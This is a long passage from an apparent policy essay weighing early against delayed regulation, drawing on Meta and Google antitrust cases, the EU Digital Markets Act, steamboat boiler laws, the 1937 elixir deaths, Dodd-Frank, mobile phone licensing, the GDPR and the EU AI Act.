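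The FTC sued in December 2020, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove future rivals. Its complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint because the FTC had put Facebook's market share above 60 per cent without properly explaining what it was a share of. The FTC rewrote the complaint, the judge let the new version go ahead, and the trial opened in April 2025.

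Market definition decided the case. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, where its main rival was Snapchat. Meta said that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that when an outage or a ban made one of the apps unavailable, people moved between Meta's apps and TikTok and YouTube. People also spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time, and 7 per cent of their Instagram time, looking at posts from friends. On 18 November 2025 he ruled for Meta.

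He did not decide whether Meta had been a monopoly in 2012 or 2020. The FTC sought an order under a statute aimed at a firm that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, and the original purchases mattered less the longer the case took.

The FTC appealed in January 2026. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October the agency was still arguing for a separate market in personal social networking. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta's claim in its brief that friends now wrote less than 15 per cent of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of those in Instagram's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has sided with Meta, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the Chamber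 disputes the FTC's account of both the competition and the statute.

### Too late, or right to wait?

One reading of these cases is that proof came only after the firms had become entrenched, when little could be done. American enforcers have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third attempt was over Google's advertising technology, which a judge found to be an unlawful monopoly but declined to split up. The states suing over search say that unless Google is banned from paying to be the default, it will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

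In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States ended up with concentrated markets and widespread corporate surveillance because it never wrote rules for search, app stores or social media. They compare the result to hasty code that programmers have to rewrite later with more work. AI companies are now building on those same markets.

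The other reading is that new rivals provided the competition that enforcers were trying to restore. TikTok was a minor app in America when Instagram was already huge, but in 2025 a judge found that Meta's market had to include it. If Congress had written detailed rules in 2015 for competition among apps for keeping up with friends, they would have covered a business that Meta has since partly abandoned. A general-purpose chatbot can answer many of the questions that people used to type into Google. On this view, waiting had option value because it let regulators learn that the monopoly they feared was temporary.

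Meta's case supports the second reading better than Google's does. As in the example of the two messaging apps, network effects protect a firm from a rival offering the same thing. TikTok instead showed people videos by strangers, chosen by software, so a new user could enjoy it without knowing anybody there. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a rival could have challenged Facebook as a place for friends, which is where the FTC had alleged a failure of competition. If that failure existed between 2012 and 2020, users lived with it for eight years and nobody will compensate them.

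In the Google case, the judge found harm, and the new competition only persuaded him to choose a milder remedy. It is unclear whether chatbots can compete without help. Google also controls Android, and in July 2026 the European Commission ordered it to give competing AI services the same access to Android's features as its own assistant, Gemini (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). An access rule like this might be what allows the next rival to enter the market.

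Neither reading can be tested properly, because nobody knows what Instagram would have become as an independent company, or what Bing would have become with half of Apple's users. But delay hurt the enforcers in both American cases. A defendant can gain from a slow case whether or not a rival appears, which gives it a reason to prolong the case with appeals. If no rival appears, the firm becomes harder to dislodge and judges hesitate over drastic remedies. If one does, the firm can say that the problem has gone away.

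### Duties set in advance

In 2018 the British government asked Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, to chair a review of competition in digital markets. In *Unlocking Digital Competition* (2019), Furman and his colleagues concluded that ordinary competition cases were too slow for markets that tip toward a dominant firm. They proposed a specialist unit that would write a code of conduct for firms with "strategic market status", meaning lasting power over a gateway that other businesses need. The unit would also make it easier for people to move their data and for rival services to connect.

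The review also dealt with mergers. The five largest technology firms had made more than 400 acquisitions in the previous ten years, and no authority had blocked any of them. Furman's panel wanted officials to weigh the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood. In a hypothetical case, a takeover has a 70 per cent chance of producing £100 million of benefits and a 30 per cent chance of eliminating a future rival worth £1 billion to consumers. An authority that considers only whether harm is more likely than not will approve the takeover, despite an expected net loss of £230 million. The earlier model is based on the same reasoning. Parliament did not adopt the panel's proposal.

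The European Commission moved faster than the British. It proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in December 2020 because it believed that network effects and other features of digital markets created risks of tipping that enforcement after the event could not sufficiently reduce. The Act skips most steps of a competition case. It presumes that a firm is a "gatekeeper" if it is large enough, normally with €7.5 billion of yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, along with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU. The firm can contest the presumption. Apple challenged the Act's application to its iPhone software and App Store and lost in court in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026).

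Gatekeepers must then follow a list of duties, whether or not anyone has proved that they harmed competition. They may not rank their own services above rivals' similar ones or combine a person's data across services without consent. They must let users remove most pre-installed apps, let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and let rival messaging services connect with theirs. Several duties generalise from earlier cases. The ranking ban comes from the Google Shopping case, and the rules on pre-installed apps resemble the Android case. In one sense, lawmakers did wait for harm, since officials had watched some of these practices for a decade, but the duties also apply to firms that have never lost a case over them.

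The duties took effect for the first six gatekeepers in March 2024, and there are now seven. A breach is much easier to prove than an abuse of dominance. The Commission opened its DMA case on Google Search on 25 March 2024 and reached a decision 28 months later, on 23 July 2026. Google Shopping took 79 months to reach the same stage. The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the new law is, because the Commission already knew the company and its results page very well. The decision also covers much more than shopping, including flights, hotels, trains and sports results. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* lists nine services, including a solitaire game.

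The European Commission fined Google €460 million over search and, on the same day, another €430 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had 60 days to end both practices. Apple and Meta had received fines of €500 million and €200 million in 2025, and both appealed.

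Britain took longer to write its law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, and chose a more tailored approach. The Act came into force in January 2025. It requires the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to investigate each firm and decide whether it has substantial and entrenched power, looking at least five years ahead, much as European telecoms regulators look ahead when they review a market. The CMA then writes requirements for that firm alone. In October 2025, six and a half years after Furman's report, the CMA gave Google strategic market status in search, and gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms. It was still only proposing its first requirements for Google's search engine in January 2026.

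### What the duties have changed

In April 2026 the European Commission published its first official assessment of the Digital Markets Act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It concluded that the Act had made digital markets fairer and more open to challenge, that two years was a short time to judge by, and that the law needed no amendment. The evidence, in the longer companion *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), is uneven.

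Some people wanted the choices that the Act gave them. When gatekeepers had to ask before combining personal data, more than 45 per cent of users refused at some firms, and up to 90 per cent did in some settings. New screens that let people pick a browser helped small competitors such as Aloha, which reported a 250 per cent increase in new users. Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and a small browser can double its users without making much difference to Safari or Chrome.

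App stores provide the best evidence that enforcement matters. Apple had to allow other stores on the iPhone, but it made people go through a long series of steps and warnings to install one. Epic Games, which runs a rival store, said 65 per cent of people who started the process gave up. After the Commission objected and Apple shortened the process in July 2025, the share fell to 25 per cent. Epic is in a long legal fight with Apple, but a change of that size in the same store is hard to attribute to anything else.

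Other duties have produced little. Between May and December 2025, Apple received 102 requests from outside developers to connect with features of its devices, and by the following spring it had released solutions for 22. Google had received 57 public requests and released none. Two start-ups now exchange messages with WhatsApp. Google offered rival search engines a licence to some of its search data, but there was no meaningful uptake because the rivals wanted more extensive and more useful data. In July 2026 the Commission specified in detail what Google must share. Mehta had ordered much the same remedy in Washington the year before. The two systems reached data-sharing by very different routes, and neither has yet shown that it can create a serious rival to Google.

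None of these figures shows that prices fell or services improved. Analysis Group, a consultancy hired by Apple, reported in 2025 that developers kept about nine in ten prices the same or raised them after Apple cut its commission in Europe. The finding is plausible despite Apple's involvement, since a developer with loyal customers has little reason to pass on a saving. The European consumer organisation BEUC instead blames poor compliance. Its *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) finds that six of the gatekeepers probably still break the rules far too often for consumers to get the full benefit.

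### Costs and delayed products

The Commission accepts that the Act imposes costs on gatekeepers and some inconvenience on users, such as extra screens to click through, but it gives no total for either in its review. *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, endorses complaints that the Commission counted the benefits and left out substantial costs, including worse services and delayed innovation. The omission is a real weakness, because nobody can tell whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test without an estimate of its costs.

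The Act also hurt some businesses it was not aimed at. When Google made room on its results page for comparison and booking sites, it left less room for links to the shops, hotels and airlines themselves. One trade association told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40 to 50 per cent of their unpaid search traffic, and small hospitality firms reported falls of 20 to 30 per cent in web traffic or direct sales. These figures come from lobbying submissions, but the mechanism is plausible. Some of the sites that gained are also gatekeepers, so a rule meant to weaken one powerful intermediary sent business to another.

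Some products also reached Europe late. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in the EU in December 2023, five months after America. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, reached European iPhones about five months late, after Apple said that the DMA's rules on connecting with rival products could weaken security. Google's AI summaries of search results arrived in the EU in March 2025, about ten months after their American launch. In 2026 Apple delayed a new AI version of its assistant, Siri. According to Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026), that delay turned the Act from a debate among Brussels insiders into a consumer issue.

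Such a delay is a loss, but it is hard to know how much of it the DMA caused. Privacy law also slowed some of these launches, and translation and local testing take time anyway. The company decides whether to hold a product back, and one that wants the law repealed has a motive to inconvenience its customers. On the other hand, a rule that obliges a firm to open each new feature to competitors makes the feature less profitable, so some delay is to be expected even from a firm acting in good faith. In any case, a five-month wait for a phone feature is easier to reverse than a market that has tipped to one platform.

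The Commission has also revised or postponed some of its own decisions. It dropped Facebook Marketplace from the list of regulated services in April 2025. The law required it to consider whether social networks should have to connect with their rivals, as messaging apps must, and it decided not to require this for now. A study it had commissioned found technical difficulties and limited demand, and the messaging rule had not been running long enough to learn from.

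## From proof to a working rule

Foundem complained about Google in 2009, and the European duties that might have helped it took effect in March 2024, eight years after it had closed its price-comparison service. Such a delay has three stages: recognition, when people take time to accept that a credible warning was right; lawmaking, when the legislature writes a statute; and implementation, when officials turn the statute into rules that firms have to obey. People who want to wait for proof usually consider only recognition and assume that a working rule will follow soon afterwards, which was far from true for American steamboats.

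### Exploding boilers

A boiler that runs low on water can burst, because the fire weakens the metal that water no longer covers. On steamboats on the western rivers of the United States, this happened mostly at or near docks. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept up steam to save time.

The first deadly explosion was in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later a panel in Philadelphia recommended that every boat have a tested boiler and two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposals. In 1824 an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, and the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. But members knew almost nothing about boilers, and the session was nearly over.

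After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis in 1830, killing perhaps sixty people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research. The Institute's investigators blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one, and that adding water to an overheated boiler, which some engineers believed caused explosions, lowered the pressure. In 1836 the Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

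Congress now had nearly everything the proof version requires, but it passed no law for two years. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House would not. Then, between April and June, explosions on the *Oronoko*, the *Moselle* and the *Pulaski* killed more than 300 people. Voulgaris recounts in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that members still argued they had too little evidence about the cause. Congress passed the Steamboat Act on 7 July.

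The Act did not produce a working rule. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, nobody told them what to look for, and the boat's owner paid them $5 an inspection. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, adds that people who understood steamboats tended to be disqualified as inspectors because they had money in building them. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems* reports at least 70 explosions and more than 600 deaths between 1841 and 1848. Prosecutors used the manslaughter section only 18 times in ten years.

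In August 1852 Congress passed another law, which required inspectors to test passenger boats' boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure and to license the engineers. Explosions continued after the law took effect in January 1853. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* reported one that killed at least seven people on a boat with an experienced and cautious engineer.

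It is hard to tell from a list of disasters whether the laws worked, because traffic on the western rivers grew about thirty-six-fold between 1825 and 1851. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, therefore divided explosions and deaths by the miles that passengers and crew travelled. By their figures, explosions per mile had already fallen by about four fifths between the late 1820s and 1850 as builders improved their boats. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. After the 1852 Act, deaths fell from an average of 0.089 per million miles over the previous ten years to 0.028 over the next eight. If the earlier trend had continued, explosions would have been nearly three times as common as they were.

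That estimate depends on only eight years of data, and a new pump that fed the boiler while the boat was stopped had spread shortly before the law. Langlois and his co-authors suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal inspection. If so, the government was also slow to distribute that research. The Institute's findings first appeared in its own journal and 500 separate copies, and the Commissioner of Patents did not publish long extracts, in a report with a print run of 10,000, until 1849.

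The 1852 Act also put nobody in charge of the nine regional supervisors. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 passengers, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The crew had rushed the repair of a damaged boiler. The disaster probably killed more than 1,700 people, and Congress took almost six more years to put the inspectors under a single head in Washington.

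### A medicine nobody had tested

Proof came much faster with Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a successful new treatment for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and no law required further tests.

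The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the FDA could seize the rest only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

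The cause was easy to establish because the victims had all taken one product and suffered the same kidney failure within weeks. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years and still was. Those deaths had not persuaded Congress to pass a bill, stalled since 1933, to replace the weak drug law of 1906.

President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. According to FDA's *Part II*, the public outcry got the bill through Congress and changed what it required of drug makers. From the day of signing, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

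### Four hundred rules to write

Regulators took far longer to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), notes that the Act called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and that the agencies had missed 104 deadlines after one year.

Congress divided the swaps market between two agencies. The CFTC took most of it, including interest-rate swaps, and its first reporting rules came into force around 2012. It first required firms to use a clearing house in March 2013, and the first margin requirements for swaps outside clearing houses followed in September 2016. The SEC took swaps on a single company's shares or debt, which probably included contracts like AIG's. It adopted a reporting rule in 2015, but the rule could not start until a firm had registered to collect the reports, and none did until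 May 2021. The SEC began applying its registration requirements to dealers on 6 October 2021, and firms had to report new swaps from 8 November, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation SBSR*.

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, had collapsed that March. It held total return swaps, contracts under which a bank pays the fund any gain in a share's price and the fund pays the bank any loss. These contracts let a fund bet heavily on a company without appearing among its shareholders. Several banks had them with Archegos, and none could see the others' contracts. The banks lost billions of dollars after the shares fell and Archegos could not pay the more than $2.7 billion they demanded, a figure reported in Synechron's *Security-based Swap Reporting* (2022).

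Congress had ordered reports of these swaps more than ten years earlier, but the reports might not have prevented the collapse. *Archegos shows up US swaps reporting shambles*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, argued that the data regulators already received had problems that the SEC's rules would not fix.

### Five delays compared

In the table below, the warning is the first time someone with standing described the danger and asked for action. Accepted proof is the event or official finding that persuaded lawmakers there was a problem. The last date is when a rule that addressed the danger began to bind firms, so the steamboat row ends with the pressure tests rather than the ineffective inspections of 1838.

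| Case | First credible warning | Accepted proof | Statute | Working rule in force | Length of each stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1922: Hoover's conference asks Congress for powers | July 1926: the controls collapse and interference spreads | February 1927 | June 1927: stations move to their new frequencies | 4 years; 7 months; 4 months | 5 years |
| Derivatives | 1994: the GAO warns that one dealer's failure could spread | September 2008: the government rescues AIG | July 2010 | About 2012 for most swaps, November 2021 for the SEC's share: reporting begins | 14 years; 2 years; 2 to 11 years | 18 to 27 years |
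| Platforms (EU) | 2009: Foundem complains | June 2017: the Commission rules against Google | September 2022 | March 2024: duties bind the first gatekeepers | 8 years; 5 years; 18 months | 14 years |
| Steamboats | 1817: the Philadelphia panel recommends valves and tests | April 1838: the *Moselle* explodes | July 1838 | January 1853: yearly pressure tests begin | 21 years; 10 weeks; 14 years | 35 years |
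| Drugs | 1933: the first bill to replace the 1906 law | October 1937: a laboratory finds the poison in the elixir | June 1938 | June 1938: proof of safety required at once | 4 years; 8 months; none | 5 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Attorney General had exposed the gap in radio law by 1912, and counting from then would add ten years to that row. For platforms, anyone applying the proof version strictly would have waited for the final judgment against Google in September 2024, six months after the new duties took effect.

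Lawmaking was the shortest stage, or close to it, in every row except platforms, where no disaster pushed lawmakers to act quickly. Most of the delay came before lawmakers accepted the proof or after they passed the statute. Implementation was quick when Congress wrote the rule into the statute, as it did for drugs, or gave one body a single urgent job, as it did for radio. It was slow when Congress left the content of the rules to people appointed by judges in 1838 and to overstretched agencies in 2010.

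The earlier model assumed that a dangerous technology had a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster each year. With its figures, an early rule with an even chance of working was worth its cost once the delay passed about eight years. The delay was shorter than that for radio and drugs, and much longer for the other three. These five are a biased sample, however, because the warning proved right in each case. Nobody keeps a record of how long governments took to respond to warnings that proved wrong.

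### What a crisis does to lawmaking

Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks a crisis is a bad time to write financial law. Legislators who want to be re-elected have to act quickly, before anyone understands what went wrong. They adopt proposals that advocates already have, often designed for a different problem, and leave the details to agencies they can blame later. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a group of scholars who hold similar views, of whom Romano is the most notable. Some call the resulting laws "bubble laws".

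Laws made after a crisis are also hard to repeal. Romano points out that Congress took decades to end the separation of commercial from investment banking, despite substantial agreement that it was flawed. Congress also took eight years to exempt just the smallest firms from one auditing requirement of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it had passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. In a later presentation, Romano (2024) reported tests showing that crises and financial laws are associated, and that laws made after a crisis have a significantly different regulatory impact. This is good evidence that crises produce more regulation, but it does not settle whether the regulation is worse. Romano proposes giving such laws expiry dates, so that Congress has to reconsider them, and letting agencies grant exemptions and run small trials.

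John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, answered this school of thought in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Financial firms are well organised and always care about the rules, while the investors and taxpayers the rules protect are scattered and usually inattentive. Coffee argues that only a crash gives the public enough force to overcome the industry's resistance. Once attention fades, the firms resume lobbying the agencies and the reform erodes. If that is right, putting an expiry date on a reform lets the industry know exactly when to attack it.

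Haste did less damage in the table's cases than Romano's argument suggests. Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1852, the one that worked, only 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* killed at least seventy people on the Hudson. It could learn from fourteen years of complaints about the previous law. The drug law drew on five years of argument, and its most important part proved to be the section on new drugs, which drafters added after the elixir deaths. Old proposals, which Romano distrusts, let Congress act quickly and still be informed. The 1838 Act fits Romano's argument better, since it was vague and passed ten weeks after the *Moselle* disaster. But Congress already had the Franklin Institute's recommendations and left out most of the standards, so lack of information was not the main problem.

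Coffee's claim about resistance fits steamboats, drugs and derivatives, where reformers had failed for years before a disaster. It is too strong for radio, because both chambers had passed bills before the airwaves fell into disorder. It is also too strong for platforms, because Europe legislated without a crisis. Industries do not always resist, either. Western steamboat owners wanted the inspection system changed in 1852, partly so that the government would pay for it.

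The evidence on erosion is mixed. *The CFTC's Role in Financial Stability from Deregulation to Reform* (Dumas, 2025) warns that the thinking behind the 2000 Act is returning. Dumas works for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, and the paper's examples are mostly new products, such as bets on elections, rather than repealed rules on swaps. Congress did, however, repeal most of a Dodd-Frank provision in December 2014 that would have pushed many swaps out of federally insured banks. The steamboat and drug laws grew stricter, but only after further disasters. Congress strengthened the steamboat law after the *Sultana* disaster and the drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. The steamboat law stayed on the books, but its enforcement decayed. In 1904 inspectors passed the *General Slocum*, which lacked adequate firefighting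 equipment, a month before it burned in New York, killing more than 1,000 people.

Only the radio case tests something like an expiry date, because the Federal Radio Commission's licensing power was limited to one year. Congress extended the power briefly in 1928 and again in early 1929, then dropped the time limit in December 1929. The deadline forced Congress to vote, but the votes never led it to seriously consider whether another system would work better. An expiry date on the 1838 steamboat Act might have saved lives. If the Act had lapsed after five years, Congress would have had to reconsider the failing law in 1843 rather than in 1852.

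The same device could have done harm in derivatives, because a ten-year limit on the Dodd-Frank Act would have run out in July 2020, sixteen months before anybody had to report a swap to the SEC. A better version would start the time limit when the rules take effect and require a named body to gather evidence on them before the vote. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* for building this kind of learning into the whole life of a rule. They concede that this is difficult in practice, because agreement is so hard to reach that governments would rather keep a rule than reopen it.

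## What it costs to regulate too early

The last section's table includes only warnings that proved right, so it may make waiting look worse than it is. Supporters of waiting can point to other laws that held useful things back for decades, or that nobody was ready to comply with by the deadline. Their best argument comes from competition law and concerns what happens after a mistake.

### Which mistakes correct themselves

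Frank Easterbrook, a law professor at the University of Chicago who became a federal judge the next year, argued in a 1984 article on the limits of antitrust law that judges often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar business practice hurts or helps customers, so they will make mistakes in both directions. If a court condemns a useful practice, the precedent forces other firms to avoid it too, and its benefits may be lost for good. He argued that the harm from a bad practice the court tolerates gradually fades, because the monopolist's high prices attract competitors. Easterbrook therefore wanted courts to apply simple filters before condemning anything, such as asking whether the firm had market power, and to accept that some bad conduct would get through.

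Suppose a mistaken ban costs the public $1 billion a year for thirty years, or $30 billion in total. An abuse that regulators tolerate costs $3 billion in its first year, but new competitors cut the damage by a third each year after that, so the total never exceeds $9 billion. The ban is the worse mistake, even though the abuse did more damage at first. If no competitor arrives and the damage stays at $3 billion a year, however, the abuse costs $90 billion over thirty years.

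So the argument depends on new firms entering the market. It is weak in a market that has tipped, where a better product may not be enough to win customers. It also fails when the harm falls on people outside the deal. A rival can win customers by undercutting high prices, but not by keeping soot off the neighbours' washing, because the neighbours are not the factory's customers. Similarly, a firm that had set aside more money than AIG to cover its swaps would have had to charge more for them and would probably have lost business. If the harm is permanent, later competition cannot repair it.

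Easterbrook's other premise is that mistaken bans last. That is plausible for court precedents, but a legislature can repeal a statute at any time, so how long bad statutes last is an empirical question.

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes a related case about AI in *Rules for Robots*. He borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules written before anyone understands the problem or knows that one exists. He accepts regulation where existing law is inadequate and market failures are substantial, which is close to the identification version of the waiting rule. He also trusts firms to fix many problems that threaten their finances or reputation. He commends, for example, OpenAI's "Superalignment" project on keeping AI systems in line with human values. OpenAI had promised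 the project 20 per cent of its computing power, but dissolved the team in 2024.

### A man walking ahead of the engine

In the 1860s the self-propelled vehicles on British roads were mostly steam traction engines, some weighing twelve to fourteen tons. Members of Parliament complained of machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide, of frightened horses, and of fatal accidents. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, with fines of up to £10.

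People had already died when Parliament wrote the red flag rule, though critics often say it was made in ignorance of the danger. AEI's blog post *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) argues that Parliament was managing a risk it knew from runaway horses, and that the flag also gave the public a false sense of security. But the debates described in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* were about collisions with heavy engines and about engines frightening horses. The rule was a fairly sensible response to a traction engine, although one member pointed out that a slower engine would block the road for longer.

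The Act caused trouble because it covered every vehicle moved by anything other than animal power. When Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built light petrol cars in Germany in the mid-1880s, British law treated such cars like fourteen-ton engines. Parliament had dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. Carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for the original restrictions and had no reason to want them lifted. In 1896 Parliament stopped requiring an attendant for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to fourteen miles an hour.

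Commentators have long said that the Acts cost Britain its early lead in cars, but nobody seems to have measured the loss. The thirty-one years from 1865 to 1896 overstate the delay, because there was no petrol car to hold back for the first twenty. The law probably discouraged the inventors who were building light steam carriages. But France soon overtook Germany, where the petrol car began, so a country could also lose a lead for reasons that had little to do with such laws.

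### Waiting for the mobile telephone

The harm from delay is easier to quantify for the mobile telephone. AT&T proposed a cellular service to the FCC in 1947. Cellular networks divide a city into small areas, each with its own transmitter, so callers a few miles apart can use the same frequency. According to the Hoover Institution review of Thomas Hazlett's history of spectrum policy, the FCC did not allocate frequencies until 1982, and licensing took another seven years. The first commercial American network opened in Chicago in 1983, four years after one in Tokyo.

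The FCC had to decide what a radio band was for before it could license anyone to use it. Half a century after the Radio Act of 1927, this system was delaying mobile telephone service, which the law's drafters had not foreseen and which no one had shown to be harmful.

In a 1991 study for the consultancy NERA, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated that the FCC's delay in licensing cellular telephone service cost the country $86 billion in 1990 dollars. They concluded that the FCC could have acted in the early 1970s and had a service running by 1973, and they valued the years of use that Americans had missed. In 1997, the economist Jerry Hausman estimated the annual loss. He treated an unavailable service as one priced so high that nobody buys it, then used prices and subscriber numbers from large American cities to estimate how much customers gained when the price fell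 from that level to the actual one. His estimates ran as high as about $50 billion a year by 1994.

Both calculations depend on things nobody observed. Suppose 20 million customers pay $600 a year, and demand falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $1,800. Customers then gain $12 billion a year from the service. If demand instead reaches zero at $3,000, the gain is $24 billion. The data come from prices people paid, so they provide little evidence about which figure is right.

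The cost of the delay also depends on when service could have started. The reviewer dates the technology to the 1940s, which is too early, since a network needs computerised switching to follow a moving caller from one area to the next. A service that opened in 1973 would have offered expensive telephones, mostly in cars, and would have been worth much less to the public than the service of 1994. Hazlett's figure of more than $200 billion a year in benefits describes a mature industry, so the reviewer goes too far in concluding from it that the FCC probably destroyed trillions. But a loss of tens of billions is credible, and the delay prevented very little harm.

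Existing businesses gained from the delay. Broadcasters were reluctant to give up the little-used television channels that the FCC eventually turned over to mobile telephones. Hazlett describes a similar case in cable television. In 1963 the FCC refused a licence to a firm that wanted to relay broadcast signals to a cable operator in Wyoming, saying it had to protect its authority over the older stations. A shortage of channels had justified that authority, and cable was a way around the shortage.

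### A third of the apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption. It requires firms to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete the data firms hold about them. It also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. It applies to any firm in the world that handles the data of people in the EU.

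Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Google publishes no full list, so they started with a partial one and added the "similar apps" Google suggested for each app until they found no new ones, repeating the search each quarter. The number of apps reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million, about 32 per cent, in the following year. New apps arrived at about half the earlier rate.

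The method tends to find new apps late, which would make entry seem to fall towards the end of the study period even if nothing had changed. To correct for this, the study compared only apps found within the same number of quarters after launch. Entry also fell by half in Apple's store.

The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them matters less than losing the apps that were never launched. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, and that the law deterred successful apps as well as failures. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about 32 per cent. They did not put a value on the privacy that users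 gained. Apps did become less intrusive, though that trend had started earlier.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a reply from researchers at Oxford, objects that the study has no control group and leaves out Google's purge of its own store. The reply attributes much of the fall in apps to that purge. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing copies of other apps and apps without a privacy policy. Abandoned apps had stayed in its store for ten years because developers paid a single fee of $25, whereas Apple charged $99 a year and continually removed such apps. On one day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, the number of apps in Google's store fell by more than 116,000. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, much as it had before.

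This is a strong objection to the headline figure, and the GDPR probably caused much less than a third of apps to leave. It is a weaker objection to the finding on new apps, since Google's purge cannot explain why fewer apps came to Apple's store. Entry there had begun to fall before the law took effect, though. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as developers anticipating the law, but Apple also tightened its rules against copied and template-built apps in 2017.

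The most direct evidence is their survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Among those who earned money from advertising, 38 per cent reported lower revenue. The survey missed developers who had left the business, and it relied on developers' own accounts of a law they had reason to dislike. It still suggests that the law did real harm, though noticeably less than the study's abstract indicates.

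### Duties postponed before they applied

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its strictest permanent duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and those that are safety parts of regulated products. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with the duties for listed uses due to apply from 2 August 2026.

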